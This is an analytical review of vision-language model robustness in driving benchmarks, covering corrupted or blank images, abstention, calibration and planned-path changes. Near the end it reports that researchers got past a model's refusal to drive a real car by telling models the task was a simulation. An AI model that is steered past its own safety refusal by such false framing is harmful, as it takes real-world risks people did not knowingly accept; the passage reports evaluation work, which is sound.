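In fog, seven of the nine models scored exactly 50.0% on the reworded questions, which is what a model gets by always choosing "Going Ahead". Five of the seven had scored between 55.0% and 59.5% with the original wording. These five almost certainly chose "Going Ahead" every time on the reworded questions. One model might reach exactly 50.0% by declining some questions and getting others right, but five are very unlikely to. Their accuracy fell because they stopped identifying turns, not because they declined to answer.

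The other corruptions that leave a picture had similar results. Over all 13 of them, GPT-4o, InternVL2, Phi-3.5 and the two Qwen2-VL models averaged between 50.2% and 52.2% on the reworded questions. LLaVA-1.5 13B, which seems to have kept choosing "Going Ahead", averaged 50.8%. Its score isn't exactly 50% because some of the 200 questions are missing from the reworded sets. The percentages are consistent with sets of roughly 170 to 200 questions.

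The results for missing frames fit Xie and colleagues' explanation better. When the question mentioned the missing frames, Qwen2-VL 7B fell to 26.2% and GPT-4o to 40.5%. Both scores are well below 50%, so the models must have declined some questions or chosen the rarer options more often. LLaVA-NeXT probably declined often under many corruptions, because its scores of 9.6% in snow and 5.7% with zoom blur are far too low for guessing among three options.

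Some scores rose when the prompt mentioned the damage, with Phi-3 gaining 17.9 points under Bit Error and Qwen2-VL 72B gaining 11.0 under Frame Lost. Most of the large gains came where accuracy had collapsed with the original wording. If those low scores were due to refusals, mentioning the damage made the models decline less often, which is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues propose.

The rewording itself may have caused some of these changes. A phrase such as "in the foggy scene" could make a model more cautious whatever the picture shows. GPT-4 may also have altered the tag that gives the object's position. Qwen2-VL 7B always chose "Going Ahead" when it had neither a tag nor a usable picture, so losing the tag could have a similar effect here.

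Xie and colleagues do not report asking the reworded fog questions with clean images, which would be a simple control. If the models still scored 50%, the wording caused the drop. If they returned to their earlier scores, the models must have combined the warning with the foggy images.

### Asking the model what is wrong with the picture

In the second experiment, the models answer a multiple-choice question directly about the corruption. The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the 12 models that Xie and colleagues tested. The first column of figures is the plain average of the five groups.

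| Model | Average | Weather and lighting | External disturbances | Sensor failures | Motion blur | Transmission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 52.17 | 53.20 | 45.00 | 50.50 | 72.50 | 39.67 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 52.13 | 59.80 | 45.50 | 52.25 | 58.25 | 44.83 |
| InternVL2 | 47.76 | 59.90 | 50.75 | 29.92 | 68.25 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 45.97 | 76.70 | 37.50 | 22.83 | 57.00 | 35.83 |
| GPT-4o | 40.36 | 57.20 | 29.25 | 44.25 | 34.25 | 36.83 |
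| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 39.29 | 61.60 | 15.50 | 24.08 | 79.75 | 15.50 |
| Dolphins | 19.49 | 54.30 | 3.00 | 9.42 | 9.25 | 21.50 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 18.24 | 21.20 | 21.25 | 9.00 | 22.25 | 17.50 |

Neither version of the paper gives the number of options or the score for random guessing. With four options, guessing would score 25%. DriveLM-Agent would then be below chance in every group, while most general-purpose models would be well above it on weather. The sensor column isn't fully comparable with the others because it includes the questions about how many cameras had failed.

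LLaVA-1.5 is central to DriveBench's argument because it always chose "Going Ahead" in the main test. One explanation is that the model couldn't detect the damage to the images, and another is that it detected the damage but answered from general knowledge anyway. DriveBench settles on the second explanation because LLaVA-1.5 did well at naming weather and motion blur.

But the 13-billion-parameter version named only 15.5% of external disturbances and 15.5% of transmission errors. A model that simply favored the words "motion blur" or the names of weather conditions would produce this pattern too. The experiment can't rule that out because it uses only damaged pictures, so it doesn't measure how often the model reports blur in a sharp one.

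A model that correctly names the damage to an image may fail to detect that the damage hides the object. In rain, people could still answer most of the perception questions, so a model that recognizes the rain is right to answer those questions. Recognizing the damage matters for safety only when the damage has removed the information the model needs.

GPT-4o's measured awareness of image damage also depends heavily on the test. It chose the right name for only 29.25% of external disturbances, but when Xie and colleagues asked the models to describe the same kind of damaged scene in their own words, its judge score of 61.98 was the highest of any model for that group. GPT-4o may have described a blurred patch well without connecting it to the label "lens obstacle", or the judge's score may have been too high.

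### Near-perfect naming in the RoboSense competition

Newer models did much better at naming corruptions in the 2025 RoboSense competition. In the official results from Kong and colleagues, the winning team scored 100%, the next two 99.04%, the fourth 90.38% and the fifth 51.92%. The organizers' baseline, Qwen2.5-VL 7B without special preparation, scored 81.70%. These percentages fit a set of 104 questions, so each question would be worth about one percentage point.

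The second-placed team, Wu and Luo, showed the model a clean picture before the damaged one for comparison. They also removed the earlier frames for these questions to keep the model's attention on a single picture. Adding the clean picture raised accuracy from 96.15% to 100%, or four more correct answers, so their model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, was already recognizing almost all the damage without it. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL 72B, averaged 52.13% on DriveBench, but the two tests used different questions and pictures, so the difference may not be entirely due to the newer model.

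The fifth-placed team had trained its model on DriveBench's 15 corruptions. Kong and colleagues write that this improved the model's ability to identify them, but the team still scored 30 points below the baseline.

Teams' scores for naming the corruption were also only weakly related to their accuracy on driving questions. Across the 11 teams in the published table, the naming score's correlation with accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions is about −0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship. The winning team named every corruption but got only about half of the perception questions right.

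### Models that can tell but answer anyway

Better evidence that models can detect a problem without acting on it comes from research outside driving. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) built a set of 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs. Half of the questions can't be answered from the photograph. He and Chen first asked eight open models and three closed ones each question, and had another model record whether the reply gave an answer or declined. Then they asked the same models whether the question could be answered.

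| Models | Task | Unanswerable questions declined or rejected | Answerable questions accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Answer the question | 11.4% | 100.0% | 55.7% |
| Open | Judge whether it can be answered | 78.0% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Closed | Answer the question | 16.3% | 98.0% | 57.2% |
| Closed | Judge whether it can be answered | 94.9% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

This design measures the false alarms that DriveBench's experiment leaves out. When asked to judge, the closed models rejected almost a third of the questions that they could have answered, so the request evidently makes models more likely to reject questions in general. But that alone wouldn't improve the last column, because half of the questions are answerable and a model that rejected more of everything would stay near 50%. The models could therefore distinguish many of the unanswerable questions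 from the answerable ones, yet they still answered most of the unanswerable ones.

He and Chen also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, just before it began to reply. They found a direction in this activity that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. A score along this direction ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 91.95% of the time when the model was only judging whether a question was answerable, and 90.01% of the time when it was about to answer directly. The information was present in both cases but rarely affected the reply. They suggest that training is responsible, because it mostly rewards models for producing an answer.

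He and Chen then trained the model to write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else. Its share of correct decisions rose from 56.67% to 86.33% on new questions from the same benchmark. The gains were much smaller on two other sets of unanswerable questions, from 53.27% to 56.84% and from 50.64% to 55.38%. The trained model was still close to chance on both sets, although He and Chen describe the result as effective generalization.

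A model can also be right to refuse but give the wrong reason. An earlier method in their comparison reads the internal signal and then makes the model begin its reply with a fixed refusal sentence. It made the right decision about whether to answer 81.33% of the time. But only 26.00% of its replies had correct content, meaning a true answer or a valid account of what the photograph lacked, compared with 30.00% for the untrained model.

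These results make Xie and colleagues' claim more plausible in general. They don't confirm it for driving, because this benchmark uses undamaged photographs in which some needed detail is out of view or unclear.

### Did refusals cause the lowest scores?

With black images, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 23.5% on the perception questions and Phi-3 scored 17.5%, both below the 33% expected from guessing. Refusals could explain these low scores. If the models chose "Going Ahead" whenever they answered, Qwen2-VL 72B must have declined about 53% of the questions and Phi-3 about 65%. If they guessed at random among the three options, they would have declined about 30% and 48%, respectively.

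DriveBench shows no example of a model declining to answer when given a black image. It prints two of Qwen2-VL 72B's replies to black images, one about a moving object and one about planning, and the model answered the question in both. The results on behavior questions, which are about the ego vehicle, also suggest that the model did not generally decline. It got 36.5% of them right with black images, more than the 25% expected from guessing. If it had declined half of them, it would have needed to get 73% of the rest right without seeing anything. It may still have declined questions about a particular object more readily than questions about the ego vehicle.

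Phi-3's judge score is another possible sign of refusals. With black images, correct options account for only 8.75 of its 32.65 points, and the other 23.9 come from explanations. With clean images, only about 8.3 points come from explanations. The rubric gives points for clarity and for mentioning sensor limitations, so a well-explained refusal could earn some of the explanation points. However, answers in a format that the accuracy count couldn't read would produce the same pattern. Counting the refusals in both models' saved replies would settle the question.

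The scoring favors the wrong behavior. LLaVA-1.5 looks robust because it always gives the same answer. A model that scored 60% with clean images and declined every question about a black one would drop to zero accuracy and look completely fragile, even though it would be much safer for a passenger to rely on than LLaVA-1.5.

### A score for declining at the right time

Counting every refusal as correct would not fix this, because a model could then get full marks by never answering. A better score would reward refusals only when the picture needed for the question is missing:

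score = share answered correctly when the picture is available × share declined when it is missing

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about one object. The relevant picture is intact for 40 of them and black for the other 60. The table compares four imaginary models on this test.

| Behavior | Picture available (40) | Picture missing (60) | Ordinary accuracy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
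| Always answers | 24 right, 16 wrong | 30 right, 30 wrong | 54% | 0% |
| Declines only when the picture is missing | 24 right, 16 wrong | 60 declined | 24% | 60% |
| Declines too readily | 12 right, 8 wrong, 20 declined | 60 declined | 12% | 30% |
| Never answers | 40 declined | 60 declined | 0% | 0% |

Under ordinary accuracy, the model that always answers ranks first, with more than twice the score of the model that declines only when it should. The new score reverses their order and is zero for a model that always answers or never answers. It is best to report both shares along with their product, since either one can make the product low.

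DriveBench could use this score for Camera Crash and Frame Lost, because it is known which images were replaced with black. Fog is harder to score because someone would have to check whether each object is still visible, and the 15 keyframes in the human test are too few for that. Questions about the whole scene would also need a different rule, because a good answer would list what the working cameras show and state which directions are missing.

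The test should not include "can't tell" among the options. Such an option reminds the model that it can decline, so the test can't show whether it would decline unprompted, a criticism He and Chen make of earlier benchmarks. A careful guess should count as declining if the model makes clear that it is guessing. For example, "The camera shows nothing, but a car in this position is usually going straight" warns the user and also gives them general knowledge.

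Models might also learn to decline whenever they receive a black picture, without considering the question. He and Chen found such a shortcut in a benchmark whose makers had blanked out cells in pictures of tables. A simple classifier could correctly identify over 99% of one class of these pictures without reading the question. To prevent this, a driving test could supply all six pictures and black out one that the question doesn't concern, in which case a model that understood the problem would still answer.

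### Repairing the picture instead of declining

In Robust Agentic Utilization, a VLM instead uses its awareness of corruption to pick a restoration program for an object detector. Xie and colleagues trained the restoration programs on 600 images from 100 keyframes.

The table shows how much this changed the score of two detectors, BEVFormer and DETR3D, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Corruption | BEVFormer | DETR3D |
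|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Dark | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| Fog | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Snow | +24.4 | +22.2 |
| Motion Blur | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| Color Quantization | −6.7 | −5.2 |
| Average of six | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Average without snow | +0.9 | −0.4 |

Almost all of the average gain comes from snow. Excluding snow, BEVFormer gained very little and DETR3D got slightly worse, so the method is promising for snow but has not been shown to work more generally.

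According to Xie and colleagues, the VLM, InternVL2, recognized weather well but identified motion blur only 17.4% of the time. The same model scored 68.25% for the motion group on DriveBench's naming questions, so its apparent ability to notice corruption depends heavily on how the test presents the task. Both detectors still improved on motion-blurred images, which suggests that the wrong restoration program sometimes helped too.

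With reduced colors, by contrast, InternVL2 identified the damage 99.7% of the time, but the restoration program made the pictures worse for both detectors. The system would have done better to leave them alone. Restoration could also harm clean pictures, which a VLM might mistake for damaged ones, but Xie and colleagues report no detector scores for clean pictures that passed through the system.

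## Whether the finding holds for other questions, newer models and driving actions

DriveBench tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about 200 keyframes from one dataset. Xie and colleagues write that they don't know whether the results extend to newer models, or to models that output a path for the car instead of sentences. Later studies cover both, along with other kinds of questions, but few remove the images completely.

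### A second dataset and a repeated score of 15.44

Xie and colleagues' own check used BDD-OIA, where a model looks at a driving scene and predicts which actions are possible. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of the predicted actions that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct actions that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

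The table shows the scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Images | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL 7B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.00 | 15.57 | 20.67 | 29.09 |
| Snow | 27.92 | 15.43 | 16.16 | 15.66 |
| Color Quantization | 28.45 | 15.43 | 20.81 | 17.36 |
| Motion Blur | 26.31 | 15.79 | 28.18 | 27.71 |
| Saturate | 25.84 | 15.64 | 20.99 | 20.69 |
| Lens Obstacle | 27.38 | 15.49 | 19.45 | 25.32 |
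| Black | 17.64 | 15.44 | 15.44 | 15.44 |

Three models scored exactly 15.44 with black images. Different models are unlikely to match this closely unless they give the same answers, so all three probably gave one fixed answer to every question. A fixed answer could produce this score if, for example, the score is averaged over four possible actions and the action the model always predicts is correct in about 45% of the scenes.

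LLaVA-NeXT did badly in every condition, staying within 0.4 points of that score, so it was probably giving nearly the same answer with clean images too. Its stable score doesn't show that it handles corrupted or missing images well.

Xie and colleagues conclude that scores with corrupted images remain close to the clean ones, as in DriveBench. This holds for the two LLaVA models but not for Phi-3.5 or Qwen2-VL 7B. Clean images had added 13.7 points to Phi-3.5's score; snow removed 13.4 of them, and a reduced set of colors removed 11.7. Qwen2-VL 7B also lost most of its gain from clean images in snow, but with motion blur it scored 7.5 points above its clean result. Blur can't add information about the scene, so it may have pushed the model toward an answer that happened to be correct more often.

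The results with black images differ more clearly from DriveBench's. All three models that beat the fixed answer with clean images lost at least five points without them. Phi-3.5 scored slightly higher without images on DriveBench's multiple-choice questions, but here it lost almost half its score. LLaVA-1.5 7B, which seemed to answer "Going Ahead" to every perception question in DriveBench, lost 9.4 points. A model's answers can therefore depend on the images for one set of questions but not for another.

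### Accuracy on theory tests and on questions about objects

Mammen and colleagues covered more kinds of questions in October 2026, using images with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. They tested three general-purpose models and two driving models. One of the driving models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, is designed mainly to plan a path but can also answer questions.

The table shows accuracy in percent on two of the four datasets. DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, with two to four options each. NuScenes-QA-mini has questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, such as how many there are or whether one is moving. The models answered these questions in their own words.

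| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, damaged | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | NuScenes-QA-mini, glare | NuScenes-QA-mini, other damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 53.8–56.4 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6–41.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 53.3–54.7 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 34.6–36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 51.6–53.8 | 44.5 | 37.2 | 39.8–44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 50.7–52.2 | 35.3 | 36.4 | 36.3–37.7 |
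| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 | 44.3–45.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 43.6–47.4 |

On the theory questions in DrivingVQA, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any kind of damage. These losses could be chance, because the sample of 1,000 questions gives each score a margin of error of about three points. On the questions about objects in NuScenes-QA-mini, four of the five models lost between 4.9 and 12.6 points under glare. Qwen3.5-9B lost the most, though it gained 0.6 points under glare on DrivingVQA.

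The difference probably arises because someone who knows the rules of the road can narrow down the answer to a theory question without seeing every detail, while counting cars is harder when a bright patch covers some of them.

Mammen and colleagues didn't test black images, so it is unclear how much the images contributed to the stable DrivingVQA scores. Even the NuScenes-QA-mini scores may depend a good deal on the text. Qian and colleagues' question-only model scored 53.4% on the full NuScenes-QA test, higher than any of these five models scored on the smaller set with clean images. Training on that dataset's questions gave it an advantage, so the comparison is rough.

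The other two datasets add little evidence. On STRIDE-QA Bench, whose questions are about distances and directions, no model got more than 20% right under any condition. The last dataset has only 50 questions, so each answer changes the score by two points.

Another experiment suggests that a model's scores on the theory questions can stay stable even if it uses the pictures. Mammen and colleagues used a model's own attention to emphasize the relevant parts of each image. This raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on DrivingVQA by 6.7 to 7.8 points, with clean and damaged images alike. The emphasis would have made no difference if the model had taken nothing from the images. On NuScenes-QA-mini, however, the same method lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy in every condition.

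### Confidence when the image is damaged

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the model also reports low confidence. Mammen and colleagues therefore measured calibration, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

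calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)² over individual answers, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures, and Mammen and colleagues report them as percentages.

Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B gave almost a third fewer correct answers on NuScenes-QA-mini, and its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4. If the model was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, and it barely changed, from 91.6% with clean images to 92.9% with glare.

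Confidence can also become less useful even when accuracy doesn't change. For example, a model might get five of ten questions right with clean images and five right again with damaged ones.

| Images | Confidence in the five right answers | Confidence in the five wrong answers | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 50% | 50% | 30 | 13 |
| Damaged | 70% | 70% | 50% | 20 | 29 |

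When the images are clean, a user could accept the confident answers and ignore the rest. This doesn't work with damaged images because the model is equally confident in every answer. The calibration error still improves because the model's confidence is closer to its average accuracy. The Brier score gets worse because it also depends on whether the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

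DriveFusionQA, whose accuracy rose slightly with damaged images, showed a milder version of this pattern. Under glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, its calibration error improved from 23.8 to 22.0, but its Brier score worsened from 27.2 to 28.5. Most driving benchmarks report only accuracy, so they would have shown a small improvement.

### How many answers should change with the weather?

Gangisetty and colleagues (November 2026) wrote 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 driving pictures. They changed the weather in clear pictures and, for comparison, reworded questions without changing their meaning. The table shows the results for weather questions, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the published consistency under rewording.

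| Model | Accuracy with images | Answers changed by weather | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 27.9 | 12.9 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 28.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 32.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 39.3 | 19.1 |

For five of the six models, changing the weather in the pictures altered more answers than rewording the question did, so the pictures evidently had some effect. Moondream's answers changed less with fog, rain and snow than with rewording.

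Gangisetty and colleagues consider these rates low, but many answers should stay the same when the weather changes. The right rate depends on how many questions have a different correct answer in the new weather, and the main paper doesn't give that number. A changed answer can also be a new mistake. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was less accurate than three of the models that changed theirs less.

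Gangisetty and colleagues made the snow pictures with an image generator, which may change other details of the scene along with the weather. Some answers may have changed because of those details rather than the snow.

They also ran every question with a blank image. They describe the models' performance without images as strong, and say the models sometimes gave confident driving advice and sometimes refused. But the main paper gives accuracies only for the runs with images, so readers can't calculate how much the images added to accuracy.

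Gangisetty and colleagues report accuracy overall and separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no. From these figures we can work out the share of each kind, and so what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Always answering "no" would score about 54% on the weather questions and about 75% on the questions they built from DriveLM's annotations. Of the six models tested with images on the DriveLM questions, only Qwen2.5-VL did better than that, at 78.8%. A strong score without images on those questions would therefore be weak evidence of anything except a habit of answering "no".

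Even when the models rely on a question's text, they don't always account for its exact wording. When Gangisetty and colleagues added a negation to the weather questions to reverse their meaning, five models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%. Random guessing would score 50%.

### Planned paths under noise, fog and darkness

A car acts on a planned path, so image damage matters most if it changes where the car goes. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, tested whether it does with Alpamayo R1, an earlier NVIDIA model. The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent movement, then writes a short explanation and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving situations with clean images and with eight kinds of damage.

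They measured the average distance between the planned points and the car's actual positions. They also recorded how often the model's explanation differed, by even one word, from the one it gave with clean images.

| Images | Average error in meters | Explanations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – |
| Very light noise | 2.01 | 18.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% |
| Bright | 2.06 | 31.9% |
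| Dark | 2.06 | 39.0% |
| Moderate noise | 2.07 | 35.0% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% |
| Heavy noise | 2.16 | 45.4% |
| Severe noise | 2.30 | 52.7% |

The average error barely changed, much like the scores in DriveBench. A rule of continuing straight at the same speed gave an error of 6.32 meters, and even with severe noise the model kept 93% of its advantage over that rule. But the rule is a weak baseline here, because Alpamayo R1 also receives the car's past motion as input and might predict the path well even with black images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj didn't test this.

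They did compare the planned paths with each other, which shows more than the average error. Under severe noise, 70.6% of the paths differed from the clean-image path by more than 5 meters on their measure. They describe this as enough to leave the lane at highway speed. Their formula, however, combines the distances at all 64 points:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If the two paths were the same distance apart at every point, a deviation of 5 meters would mean they were about 0.6 meters (5/√64) apart. That is still a real change, but much smaller than 5 meters.

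The paths therefore changed more than the average error did, which shows that the damage to the images affected the model's planning. A model can plan a path that is two meters off with clean images and a different path that is about two meters off with noisy ones, just as two different sets of answers can have the same accuracy.

The explanations often changed along with the paths. The average deviation was 4.1 meters when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 meters when it changed, which the same conversion turns into typical distances of about 0.5 and 2.7 meters. In one example, the model first planned to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With severe noise, it apparently no longer detected that vehicle, and it planned to continue in its lane because nothing needed its attention.

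Some of the changes may have nothing to do with lost information. The model chooses its words partly at random, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed so that the same input always gives the same output. A tiny change to the input can still lead the model to choose a different word, which can then change the rest of the explanation. This may be why very light noise changed 18.1% of the explanations but had almost no effect on the error. Repeating the clean run with different seeds would show how many changes to expect from chance.

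The model's explanations did not indicate that the camera images were poor. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the explanations described the lane ahead as clear just as confidently with damaged images as with clean ones. They suggest monitoring the explanations for changes instead, but this would be difficult on the road because their method compares each explanation with one from an undamaged copy of the same image.

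The recordings also don't change in response to the model's plans. In a moving car, a bad plan changes what the cameras record next, and small errors can build up.

### What "without vision" means in DriveAction

*DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide direct evidence about driving decisions without images. It tested 12 models on real situations recorded by drivers of cars from the Chinese manufacturer Li Auto, and the models chose actions such as changing lanes or slowing down. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 3.3 points "without vision input" and by 8.0 points without vision or language input.

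But they don't appear to have removed the camera images. By their description, the prompt included three camera frames, the navigation instruction and the car's speed in every condition. Before each decision, they also gave the model answers to simpler questions about the same scene, some about what was visible and some about what it meant. "Without vision" means they left out the answers about what was visible.

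The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to tell a model what is in the picture. Average accuracy was 90.7% with all the hints and 82.7% without any. Neither figure shows how well the models would do if the frames were black and they still knew the speed and route. Zheng and colleagues' test of DriveAgent-R1 comes closer to measuring this because it removed the images.

### Newer models with no images

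DriveRX's developers and the RoboSense organizers tested newer models on corrupted images but published no results with black images. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GeoDrive-Bench*, removed the images. Their 5,053 multiple-choice questions are about traffic rules that differ between six countries, and the model has to recognize the country from clues such as road signs and license plates. They tried to word the questions so nobody could answer them from the text alone.

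The table shows accuracy in percent for three open models. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained the traffic rule that applied.

| Model | With image | Without image | With image and rule | With rule, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 45.5 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 47.2 | 77.7 | 64.6 |

All three models lost between 11 and 15 points when they had neither the image nor the rule. The loss was more consistent than in DriveBench, where half the models kept their accuracy on the perception questions. The newer models still kept more than three quarters of their score. Ma and colleagues think cautious answers, such as slowing down or yielding, explain part of the remaining score.

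Every model did better with the text of the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. Gemma3-12B gained only 5.8 points from the image once it had the rule. Much of the difficulty of these questions comes from the local law, and a model that has the rule can often pick the right option without an image of the road.

Models may behave differently when they are allowed to decline to answer. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, gave models that option. They built 20,151 questions from nuScenes and asked each one twice, once with enough views to support the answer and once with something essential missing, such as an earlier frame or another camera's view. When something essential was missing, the right response was to abstain. They didn't blur or darken any images.

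With the images removed entirely, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions (96%). The models in DriveBench, by contrast, kept answering questions about black images. The two tests aren't equivalent, because DriveBench's instructions never mention abstaining. But the result shows that a 2026 model can detect that it has no image and abstain when the instructions allow it.

Partial evidence was much harder. The table gives results in percent for the five models, none of which had trained on these questions.

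| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Abstained without it | Both, on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 69.47 | 44.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 49.26 | 17.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 44.06 | 13.71 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 41.02 | 14.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 29.33 | 8.62 |

When essential evidence was missing, Gemma-4-12B still answered about 30% of the questions and LLaVA-OneVision answered about 71%. A model can easily detect that a picture is missing, but it has to interpret the question to detect that it has the wrong picture.

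Questions about movement had some of the most extreme results. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.23% of them correctly when it had enough evidence, but it both answered correctly with enough evidence and abstained without it on only 1.08%. It almost always answered, even when the pictures could not show movement.

This matters for DriveBench's perception questions, which ask how an object is moving but show only a single moment. By Nguyen and colleagues' standard, some of those questions may lack enough evidence even with clean images. A model would then have to guess with or without the images, so removing them would barely lower its score. But this can't be true of most of the questions, because people got 93% of their sample right from the same single frames.

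Nguyen and colleagues greatly improved the ability of Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to abstain by training them on pairs of this kind. Both models then handled more than 80% of the test pairs correctly and answered fewer than 2% of the questions that lacked evidence. The test scenes were new, but the questions followed the same design as the training questions, so the improvement may be smaller on questions designed differently.

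These tests cover only open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Ma and colleagues left out closed models because they can't inspect or retrain them. No one appears to have published a driving test with black images on the leading closed models of 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, is still the closed model with the best-known result.

### GPT-6 Astra steers a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) provides evidence that one leading model can use camera images to drive. Four general-purpose models had to steer a Toyota Corolla slowly along a 127-meter course marked by cones in a parking lot, with one left turn and two right turns, and stop in a zone marked by blue cones. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

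Each model could request the car's current camera pictures, speed and steering angle, then send a command such as "right, 30% steering, 1.2 meters per second, 12 seconds". The car kept moving while the model chose a command. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed |
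| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. It almost certainly used the pictures, because the prompt described the goal but not the route. Memory of the first attempt could have helped it with the first half of the course, but it had never driven the second half. It requested pictures 33 times on the second attempt, up from 13 on the first.

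Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, usually because the model placed the lane on the wrong side of a line of cones. GPT-5.6 Sol took a cone's color to show which side of the lane it marked. These models misinterpreted cones they could see, which is a different failure from answering without using the images. Outdated images also caused problems. GPT-6 Astra's car typically traveled about 4 meters between the last image and the command based on it.

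During development, the camera images sometimes influenced the models more than the text did. GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive a real car, so Ramabadran and colleagues tried telling the models that the task was a simulation. Some began to drive, then concluded from the images that the car was real.

These results don't show how such a model would answer DriveBench's questions. In the parking lot, the text contained nothing that could replace the pictures, and a wrong guess soon took the car over the cones. A DriveBench question may include an object's position, and a plausible guess gets the same score as an answer based on the image. A model that looks carefully when it has to may still guess from the text when the question makes that possible.

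The test also included no blank or damaged images, and each model had only one conversation. A blank-camera run would be simple to add in a simulator. The researchers could black out the camera halfway around the course, keep the speed and steering readings going, and record whether the model stopped the car or kept sending commands.
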